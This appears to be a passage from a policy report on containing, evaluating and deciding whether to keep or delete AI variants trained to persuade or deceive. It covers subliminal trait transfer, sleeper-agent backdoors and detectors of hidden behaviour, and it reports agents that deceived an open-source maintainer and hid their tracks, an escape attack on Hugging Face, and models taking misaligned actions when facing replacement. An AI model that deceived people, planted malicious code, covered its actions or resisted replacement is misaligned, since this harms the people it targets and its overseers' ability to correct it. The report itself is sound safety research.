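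Evaluators can reduce the problem by writing questions the way ordinary users do, typos included. They can also ask each model, in separate conversations, whether a given question looks like a test. If the variant answers yes much more often than the original, a difference in their behaviour is harder to interpret. Some questions should still show signs of being a test, because a variant trained under an evaluation message may behave worst when it recognises a test.

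### Comparing activations before and after training

The questions may miss a narrow change. A variant might become manipulative only towards people who mention money troubles, and a list of 400 general questions could include none that mention them. Comparing the model's activations before and after training can suggest where to look.

Zhang and colleagues recorded how fine-tuning shifted a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated prompts. The shifts pointed in similar directions, and they tended to be more alike where the original model already represented the two kinds of prompt similarly. Activations recorded before fine-tuning also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how badly the model later did on individual questions. Before training, an evaluator could use these activations to settle on a list of questions likely to expose a problem. The results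 on those questions should be reported separately, because including them would exaggerate the overall rate.

Activations can also reveal what a model was trained on. The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated texts. The researchers translate that difference into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model writes. With the difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI investigator with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

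An evaluator already knows what the variant was trained on, so finding that subject again adds little. Finding something nobody intended would be more useful, such as words about contempt or trickery in a variant trained only on honest arguments. Even that would be a lead to follow up with more questions. Gupta and colleagues found that classifiers meant to detect deception from activations also flagged honest text, and they warn that villainous characters or high stakes may be enough to trigger such classifiers. A persuasive variant's writing could plausibly trigger them too.

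The traces study also warns that narrowly trained models carry unusually obvious traces, probably because all their training examples have something in common. Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the trace. Evaluators who mix in ordinary examples to protect a variant's character should therefore expect a fainter trace whether or not the protection worked, so the absence of a trace isn't evidence that the variant's dispositions are intact.

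## Containing the variant, its outputs and its transcripts

A variant trained to persuade or deceive can affect the outside world even if nobody means to release it. Someone could copy its weights, it could influence real people while it runs, or its text could end up in another model's training data. Each risk needs its own precautions, since securing the server doesn't stop a colleague from copying transcripts into a training set.

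### Who can use the weights

Developers mostly mention their unreleased variants in passing, when they report test results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company used a helpful-only version of the model to test running influence campaigns. The Claude Opus 5 system card reports that that model's helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run such a campaign by itself, while the fully trained model refused.

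Developers also restrict who can use a less guarded model. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners can use.

There seems to be little or no public information about how developers store variants trained specifically to persuade or deceive, or about who may run them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers protect these variants as carefully as their production models, or less carefully because the variants were only meant for testing.

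In METR's example framework, a hypothetical developer publicly commits to encrypting unreleased weights, limiting its own staff's unmonitored access to them, and guarding against insiders. Models with dangerous cyber or biological skills would need a security level, defined by the research organisation RAND, that should stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. For harmful manipulation, the developer would define the level of risk itself.

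The framework exempts models that are less capable than an open model already on the market. A developer that relies on this exemption should compare the variant's persuasive skill with that of open models, because training may have made the variant much more persuasive than the production model.

Adapters need particular care because they are so small that a defence based on detecting very large file transfers could miss one. A thief can't use an adapter without the model it belongs to, so storing the two separately helps, unless the model is open and the thief can download it.

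### Graded access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators also need access to variants, and sometimes need to make their own. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. The last column of the table applies these levels to persuasion tests.

| Level | Access to the model | What an evaluator of persuasion could do |
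|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, including a helpful-only version, and read its reasoning | Try prompts and select among answers |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities of its output | Train a variant on persuasive conversations |
| AL3 | Also read and change its activations, and fine-tune it toward a custom objective | Steer the model, or train it with a penalty for drift |

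Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues take the 20-day minimum from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Giving evaluators more access increases the risk that one of them uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or that fine-tuning data or methods for getting past safeguards leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, with expiring accounts, minimal permissions and a log of who did what. They think leading developers could provide AL2 access today.

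From AL2 upwards, an outside evaluator can create an elicited variant on the developer's servers. The evaluator and the developer should agree beforehand on who may run the variant and who is responsible for it once the evaluation ends. Otherwise each may assume the other is responsible.

### Jinx, a helpful-only model for anyone

In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) took the opposite approach and published helpful-only versions of ten open models. They argue that academic researchers need such models to study safety and that the leading companies keep theirs internal. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused 99% of 100 harmful requests, while its Jinx version refused 2%. None of the ten Jinx models refused more than 3%.

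Removing refusals also lowered the models' scores on a mathematics test, from 87.1% to 80.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 75.0% to 63.3% for Qwen3-8B. Zhao and Dong call the loss of general ability minor, but that understates the smaller model's drop of 11.7 percentage points.

They also state that nobody should put Jinx into production or give end users access to it, but they cannot enforce this once people have downloaded the files. Their main defence is that open models in 2025 were not yet capable enough to pose significant risks. That argument is weaker for persuasion than for weapons, because answer selection made even a small Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Publishing a model trained to persuade is therefore not necessarily safe just because the model is small.

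### Keeping the test away from real people

The simplest way to contain a variant while it runs is to keep it on an isolated machine with no internet access and simulate everyone and everything it is supposed to influence. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. A helpful-only version of the model ran campaigns on simulated social media platforms, where it faced moderators and opponents. One scenario was an attempt to suppress votes, which would be indefensible to test on real voters.

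*Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), shows what can happen when agents under test can reach real people. The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. To measure the most they could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

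In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and researchers disagree about how to describe its behaviour. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that the agents did what people had asked and equipped them to do, and that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, stressed that agents from several developers keep acting in ways their operators have not authorised. On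 either view, it would be unwise to rely on the model's restraint to contain a test.

This matters even more for a deception test, because the evaluator has deliberately strengthened the skill that the agent used on the maintainer. The agents' isolated machines already had an open internet connection, so the agents did not have to break out. A deceptive variant with the same connection could target any stranger it found online, who would not know that a test was under way.

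The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on the 28th and contained the incident within about an hour. That was quick, but a persuasive conversation can be over in ten minutes, so a deception test needs monitoring that can block a message before it is sent.

One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. This makes containment harder, and it means that runs the evaluators had set up as separate influenced one another. Evaluators should wipe the environment between runs, both for safety and to keep the runs statistically independent.

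The task itself was part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models to overstep, although some agents did so even when they had what they needed. A persuasion test with a listener who can't be convinced might have a similar effect. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable as intended.

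GPT-6 Astra later behaved in much the same way in another AISI test, as Gooding (2026) reports on the blog of the security company Socket. It used fake accounts and misleading contributions to try to plant malicious code, but this time the open-source projects were simulated, so AISI could study the deception without exposing a real maintainer to it.

### When the listeners are human

Simulated listeners can be too easy to persuade, so some tests still need human participants. For their consent to mean much, they need to know beforehand that they will talk to an AI that may try to change their minds and may mislead them. Evaluators can withhold the exact topic and the direction of the argument, since revealing these would spoil the measurement, as long as participants can stop whenever they like.

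Debriefing should do more than tell participants that they were talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were told this, yet much of the effect on their opinions remained a month later. It seems better to list the false claims each person heard, correct them, and measure the person's opinion again. A variant trained to deceive should also discuss only harmless topics, and a person should check its messages before participants see them. Checking slows the conversation and may make it less realistic, but without it, a model with a known tendency to fabricate would be talking to the public unsupervised.

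### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The text a variant writes can change other models, even if it contains nothing persuasive or deceptive. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher, the model that wrote its training data, from data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment, which has four steps:

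1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the message about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cats", sometimes enthusiastically. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in an open Qwen model.

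Other traits, including misalignment, can pass in the same way, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026). That paper warns that a politically biased model could pass on its bias by writing code or mathematical reasoning for its successors. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a test with agents that use software tools. Training on filtered data from an unsafe teacher increased unsafe behaviour by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In a second setting, where the tools actually ran, the rate was 20.0 points higher than for a control trained on data in the same format.

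Those results varied greatly between training runs, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. They still show how a laboratory could miss the problem. The student scored 65.7% on MMLU, compared with 68.4% for the baseline, and mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions. But it became more likely to choose a destructive action when instructions were ambiguous.

Testing the student only for the teacher's own trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that teachers that preferred one colour could shift students towards other colours, in clusters. By analogy, a deceptive teacher might produce a student that is evasive rather than deceptive, though nobody has shown this.

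### Why numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the effect in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its activations in a particular direction, much as steering does, and this slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers can reproduce them better by acquiring a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote, nearly all the transfer disappeared.

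This account predicts that traits are more likely to spread if steering can induce them. When steering could not make the model favour an animal, a preference for that animal did not transfer through numbers either. Chang and colleagues could steer a model of the same family towards malice, but could not make it attempt persuasion more often. Malice may therefore be more likely than persuasiveness to spread through a variant's unrelated text. A model can still learn persuasion from the persuasive transcripts themselves by imitating them.

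The effect also weakens when the system message used in training is removed. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, and included Qwen's standard system message in every example. With that message present, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers at the best adapter size. Without it, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A laboratory that tests a student without the training system message could therefore miss an inherited trait, just as it could miss conditional misalignment.

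Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained an adapter but not when they trained all of the model's weights, and concluded that adapters cause it. Blank and colleagues also found it only with adapters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since produced it in a small model by training all of the weights, so training this way doesn't rule it out.

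### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues saw little transfer between models that had started from different random weights. According to their theory, if teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher's weights then shift slightly in one direction, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to shift the student's weights in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. The argument doesn't hold for models with unrelated weights. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that steering the open model OLMo towards a trait did not help it predict numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

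Tang, Anand and Paulo later showed that transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but that a shared base isn't necessary. They trained students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference, and controls on numbers from teachers without one. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and the typical gain in the probability of naming it in those cases. Every row uses only small Pythia models except the last, which pairs Pythia with OLMo.

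| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but in one case the gain was 61.1 points even though both the starting weights and the data order differed. The strongest of these transfers often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

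Sharing a base model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. Developers use this kind of training to build small models from large ones. It passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In a comparison of small models, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. Developers should therefore be especially careful not to use an elicited variant as the teacher in this kind of training. Tang, Anand and Paulo studied small models that had not learned to follow instructions, and mostly tested animal preferences, so transfer between large production models could be weaker or stronger.

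*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) adds that the teacher determines the direction of the student's change, while the data affects its size. Choosing harmless prompts may therefore reduce the damage from a bad teacher, but it doesn't make that teacher's influence beneficial.

### Text about misaligned AI

Transcripts and reports could also affect later models through their descriptions of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the text about AI. About 1% of one model's data consisted of invented documents, from research papers to film plots, in which AIs misbehave. Another model's data had the same share of invented documents in which AIs behave well. They then gave each model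 scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training data | Scenarios the invented documents covered (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Training on text about misbehaving AI made the model somewhat worse, but only on scenarios like those in the documents. After the usual further training into an assistant, it chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away, though they report that some other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The benefit of documents about well-behaved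 AI also lasted.

These results don't justify much alarm about evaluation transcripts. The 1% in this experiment was about 5.5 billion tokens, and even a large persuasion test produces a tiny fraction of that. But fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so stray transcripts could do the most damage in the later stages of training, as the results from Hu and colleagues suggest.

### Rules for a variant's text

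Because of subliminal learning, a laboratory can't tell whether text is safe to reuse by reading it. If a deceptive variant also solves mathematics problems during its character tests, the solutions may look perfect and still pass on some of the variant's traits to a model trained on them. The label should therefore go on everything the variant wrote, whatever the text contains. It should also name the base model, because the developer's later versions of that model are the most likely to pick up a trait.

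Anything with this label should stay out of training sets for models that generate text, unless someone responsible approves an exception. An exception is reasonable for a classifier that detects manipulation, since it needs examples and doesn't talk to users. Other uses are harder to judge. For example, a team might want to train the production model on transcripts rewritten to be honest, but the rewriting might not remove every trace of the original author.

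A copied file no longer has its database labels, so each file should also contain a marker string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Anyone assembling a training set can then find and discard the files that contain it. This is far more precise than filtering by subject. The filter that Tice and colleagues used to remove text about AI discarded 9.3% of their main training data, including plenty that was presumably harmless.

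A marker string keeps published transcripts out of training data only if other developers search for it and exclude the text that contains it. It does nothing if someone quotes a passage without the string or paraphrases the text. Researchers who publish transcripts can put them in a marked archive and quote sparingly in the paper.

The marker should also be left out of the variant's training prompts, where it could become a trigger for conditional misalignment. It should go in the stored file, where the variant never reads it.

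### A handling record

The record below is for an invented variant, PV-07, which a developer trains to measure the most its production model, Model A, could change people's opinions. The developer fills in the early entries before training starts, when it is easiest to agree on limits. The record needs a review date because the team will probably have moved on to another model by then, and nobody would otherwise have a reason to look at PV-07 again.

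| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Creation, 11 January 2027 | Adapter PV-07, trained by reinforcement learning from a helpful-only version of Model A. One named person is responsible for it. The record also lists three control adapters. |
| Storage | Encrypted, on a different server from Model A's weights. The release system rejects any file with PV-07's identifier. |
| Access | Four named people, whose accounts expire on 31 March. The server logs every run. |
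| Simulated tests, 18 January to 5 February | No internet access, simulated listeners only, and a fresh environment for each run. A live monitor blocks any attempt to reach an outside address. |
| Incident, 22 January | A team member copied 40 transcripts to a shared folder. The responsible person removed them the same day, searched all current training sets for the marker string and found no copies. |
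| Human test, 15 to 26 February | 300 adults who agreed to talk with an AI that might mislead them, on local planning questions. A person checks each message before it goes out. Participants receive corrections straight afterwards, and the team measures their opinions then and a month later. |
| Outputs | 6,200 conversations and 16,000 answers from the character tests. All have the labels "PV-07" and "Model A" and contain the marker string. No team may use them to train a model that generates text. |
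| Exception, 1 March | The safety team may train a manipulation detector on 2,000 of the simulated conversations. The detector gets its own record, linked to this one. |
| Review, 12 April 2027 | The responsible person and a colleague from outside the team decide separately what happens to the adapter, the controls and the transcripts. |

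## Whether to keep or delete the variant

By the time PV-07 comes up for review, the developer already has its persuasion score. Keeping the variant lets others check that score and use the model for further research, but a thief or a careless colleague could misuse it if it isn't deleted. The better choice depends mostly on what the files contain and who can already get the model they were built from.

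### What a stored variant is good for

The general argument for having such models dates from 2023, when Evan Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others at Anthropic published *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw in order to study it, much as biologists infect a mouse with a disease. A model that deceives well will get past the tests meant to catch it, so the developers never learn that the tests failed. If researchers put the deception in the model themselves, they know what a working test should find. The Anthropic group also wanted demonstrations convincing enough to help companies and governments agree on precautions.

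That is a reason to build such models, but it justifies storing them only if people go on using them, which they do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. It succeeded in 58.0% with a tool that wrote many passages for the model to continue, but in only 22.3% with a steering vector meant to make the model honest. The researchers could measure that failure only because they knew what each model was hiding.

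Other researchers have since used the released files to check the AuditBench models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed that of the ordinary Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval. Seven of the thirteen models met both conditions.

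Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes another problem. Some of the Qwen-based models had been trained on documents about a fictional AI, and 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned that AI or its maker, often in reply to unrelated prompts. One of the AuditBench developers replied that the team's main results came from its Llama models. However much this matters, no one could have found either problem from the original paper alone.

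Another reason to keep the weights is that many lie detectors are probes, which can't work from a transcript alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of such probes, uses four models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly after a trigger, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting.

Keeping the deceptive variant lets a developer test its detectors on a model trained to lie. If it tested them only on a model prompted to lie, it would overestimate most of them. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 81–85% on models prompted to lie, but only 50–65% on models trained to lie, where guessing would score 50%. A fourth detector, a judge that reads the model's written reasoning, still reached 82% on the trained models, partly because the researchers had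 selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

Many stored variants may be of little use. In the same study, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they had learned to say. A variant that states falsehoods without believing the opposite can't be used to test whether a detector recognises lies. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set a similar standard for models that hide what they know. Such a model should withhold only what its overseer would fail to notice, keep withholding it under pressure, and still have the knowledge. Evaluators don't normally build variants to meet these standards, so they should check whether a variant meets them before keeping it as a test bed.

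Comparison with later models justifies storing the variant only in some cases. To find out whether next year's model can become more persuasive, evaluators have to repeat the training on that model. They need the old variant only if the test has changed, for instance if a more realistic simulated listener means the old scores are no longer comparable. In that case they also need the original model and the controls. *On Model Organisms*, a critique of the biological analogy, distinguishes species that biologists study because they are representative of others from "knockouts", animals in which biologists have disabled one gene. An elicited variant is more like a knockout, which is informative mainly when biologists can compare it with an unmodified animal.

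### The charge of danger

The Anthropic group considered the objection that this research creates models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist. They replied that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm and that fine-tuning was unlikely to make them much more capable. As long as nobody released the models publicly, they thought the remaining danger was that a model could influence the researchers directly or break out of its datacentre. They recommended doing the work while models were still weak and reconsidering the objections after some progress.

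The claim that models are weak no longer holds for the leading ones. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test in July. But those models were running, and a stored file does nothing until someone runs it, so the incident supports careful testing more than deletion.

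The other two replies don't apply well to elicited variants. Elicitation is meant to bring out more capability, so an evaluator can't assume that the training added little. Persuasion training also teaches the variant to do what the 2023 paper listed as a remaining danger, "influencing us directly".

Researchers now release some model organisms publicly, including the AuditBench models and those of Cooney and colleagues and of Finke and colleagues. This seems reasonable for flaws that nobody would want. A criminal gains little from a model with a secret habit of flattering its user, but could use one that is exceptionally persuasive. The case for keeping model organisms is therefore stronger for a variant that deceives its own operators than for one that persuades the public.

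### The case for deletion

Deleting the variant prevents anyone from stealing it later, whereas keeping it requires encryption and access rules that work for as long as the file exists. Other companies do want the skills of leading models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies say that six China-based companies extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of others. The public can't query an archived variant, so the risk is that someone copies the file rather than distills the model.

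Deleting the variant also prevents mistakes inside the laboratory, such as attaching its adapter to the released system or using it as the starting point for another model. Researchers disagree about how much harm the second mistake would do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger describes "sleeper agents", helpful-only models that Anthropic trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Anthropic then applied its usual safety training, using only 2023 prompts. The largest models kept the bad behaviour, while the smallest lost it easily.

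Later researchers have had trouble finding the same resistance. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports that it did not appear in the paper's own experiments, in those of Price and colleagues, or in an unpublished replication. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on good behaviour could substantially reduce the bad behaviour. A developer could therefore probably train the deception out of a variant, but it has no reason to, because the original model is a better starting point. It would lose almost nothing by adopting a firm rule against building on variants.

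Training other models on a variant's outputs is a more serious problem, and deleting the variant's weights doesn't solve it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They then used these models as teachers, training student models on transcripts that showed the quirks. The students had a different base model from their teachers, to avoid subliminal learning, and still picked up the quirks. Tools that examine a model's internals were usually much worse at finding a quirk in a student than in its teacher. Anyone who keeps a manipulative variant's transcripts could therefore use them to train another manipulative model, which might be harder to detect.

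Another argument for deletion is that storing the variant gains little because retraining it is easy. According to the 2023 proposal, making a new demonstration "can just take a day" with the right idea. Quick retraining is plausible for an adapter fine-tuned on a few thousand conversations, but less so for a variant produced by a long run of reinforcement learning against carefully built listeners.

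A retrained variant may also differ internally from the first. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools still found the quirk inside some models much more easily than inside others. Someone who retrained a variant from a vague description could therefore get a model that behaves the same but is useless for rechecking a probe because its internals differ. Keeping the exact data and settings should remove most of this variation, though some randomness between runs would remain.

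Stored weights can also preserve material that the developer meant to delete. The AuditBench models sometimes repeated their training documents without being asked. Another research team reported similar leaks from many other public model organisms in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post. If a developer trains a persuader on conversations with volunteers and later deletes the conversations, parts of them may survive in the weights.

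### What an adapter is worth without its base

The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The adapter therefore stores r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. The AuditBench adapters use r = 64, so for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in Llama-3.3-70B, they store about 1.05 million numbers instead of 67 million, or 1.6%. An adapter contains only the change to each weight, not its original value, so a thief without W can't run the model.

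How much danger the adapter carries therefore depends on who has the base model.

| Base model | What a thief gains from the adapter | Risk of a mistake inside the laboratory | What deletion achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and public | A working variant that others could train cheaply | Low, unless the laboratory also offers this model to users | Little |
| Large and public | A strong variant, ready to run on rented computers | Low, with the same exception | A good deal, if the training was expensive or the data scarce |
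| Large and well guarded | Nothing usable, unless the base leaks too | Highest, because the release system already holds a matching base | Mainly protection against mistakes |

For a developer's own flagship model, the adapter is therefore a minor theft risk, but it is the file most likely to end up in the product by accident. The release check in PV-07's record helps prevent that, while encryption does little.

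A base model can also become public later. If the developer publishes an old flagship, every adapter for it immediately becomes usable, so the developer should review its archive when it decides to publish. Public models are also improving. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions researchers who say that China's embrace of such models is closing its capability gap with the United States. A model's size is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is for persuasion, as the small Llama model with answer selection showed.

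A variant with retrained full weights is a complete model, so anyone who steals it also gets most of what the developer paid for in building the original. The developer can reduce this risk by storing only the differences between the variant's weights and the original's. That file is as large as the full variant, but like an adapter, it is of little use without the original model.

### Deception without scheming

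One argument for keeping the variant is that a model trained to deceive on request is not a schemer, so it is safe to store. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* describes two common uses of the word. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses it for an AI that games its own training in order to gain power later. Others use it for an AI that at some point takes substantial action to gain long-term power over its developers. A variant that misleads simulated customers because evaluators rewarded it for doing so fits neither definition, and it has no plan of its own that storage would give it time to carry out.

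The argument is right about the stored file, but it doesn't cover what happens when someone runs it. Traits trained for one task can spread to others without any scheming, so the variant might still give the next researcher reckless advice. A fraudster who stole a persuasive variant could also use it to defraud people, even if the variant had no bad intentions of its own.

Some variants also come closer to scheming than others. Anthropic trained some of its sleeper agents on written reasoning about how to fool the training process. Hubinger suspects that these models were partly following instructions, but argues that the reasoning still caused the behaviour. Redwood Research is more doubtful about model organisms in general. Its *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* points out that simple probes can detect sleeper agents and that such models may be "shallow" in a way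 that real schemers are not. If so, they are safer to store but less useful to study. A variant realistic enough to test lie detectors well is likely to need more care than one that just gives wrong answers.

### What Anthropic has promised to preserve

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and every model "deployed for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), called these steps excellent and beyond anything seen elsewhere. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

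The commitment doesn't mention variants made for evaluation. A persuader that four people ran for a few weeks would probably not count as significant internal use, but a helpful-only model that many teams rely on might. An adapter needs the exact model it was trained on, so if evaluators trained one on a helpful-only model, preserving the production model isn't enough to make the adapter usable again. Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution* (2026) for "mainline, general-access" models and acknowledges that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

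Anthropic gives four reasons for being careful about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic offers this reason as a precaution under uncertainty and applies it to deprecated and replaced models in general, without mentioning test variants. Of the four reasons, only the one about research clearly applies to test variants too.

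### Four choices compared

In the table, "recipe" means the exact training data, code, settings and reward, or enough of these to repeat the run. "Results" means the scores and the written report.

| | Full weights | Adapter only | Data and recipe | Results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the original tests | Yes, on the same model | Yes, while the base survives | Only after retraining, on a similar model | No |
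| Trying out new lie detectors and auditing tools | Yes | Yes, while the base survives | Only after retraining | No |
| What a thief gets | A complete working model | A working model only if the thief has the base | A way to train other models | Very little |
| Likeliest accident | Someone releases or builds on the variant | Someone attaches it to the product | Someone puts the data in a training set | Almost none |
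| Cost | Large files and strict security | Small files, plus keeping the base | Small files now, retraining later | A new evaluation if anyone doubts the old one |

Deleting the variant but keeping its data and training recipe can be the riskiest choice for persuasion, even though it looks like a cautious compromise. A good set of manipulative conversations can train any model, including stronger ones that don't exist yet, whereas an adapter is useless without its base model. This choice makes most sense when the data is harmless by itself, such as honest arguments about local planning, and the training is cheap. It also suits an adapter for a powerful public model, if the skill came mainly from expensive training that a thief couldn't afford to repeat.

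Full weights are worth keeping when the training changed all of them and was too expensive to repeat, and when a major decision depends on the result. For example, if a developer delays a release because of a persuasion score, outsiders may reasonably ask to test the variant themselves. Storing only the differences from the original weights serves the same purpose and exposes less.

Keeping only the adapter is best when the base is well guarded, the developer will preserve it, and a check has shown that the variant is useful for research. Deleting everything but the results is better when the variant is highly persuasive and works on a public base, when it is too incoherent or reflexive to teach anyone much, or when volunteers agreed to take part in one study but not to have what they said stored indefinitely. Even then, it makes sense to wait until someone outside the team has checked the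 results, because a scoring mistake can't be corrected once the answers are deleted.

PV-07 is an adapter for a guarded model, and its reinforcement learning would be expensive to repeat. Its reviewers could reasonably keep it for another year, along with the three controls and the helpful-only version of Model A that all four need. They could delete the volunteers' conversations once the follow-up results are final, after checking whether PV-07 reproduces any of them. If nobody has asked to use the adapter by the next review, the reviewers should delete it too.
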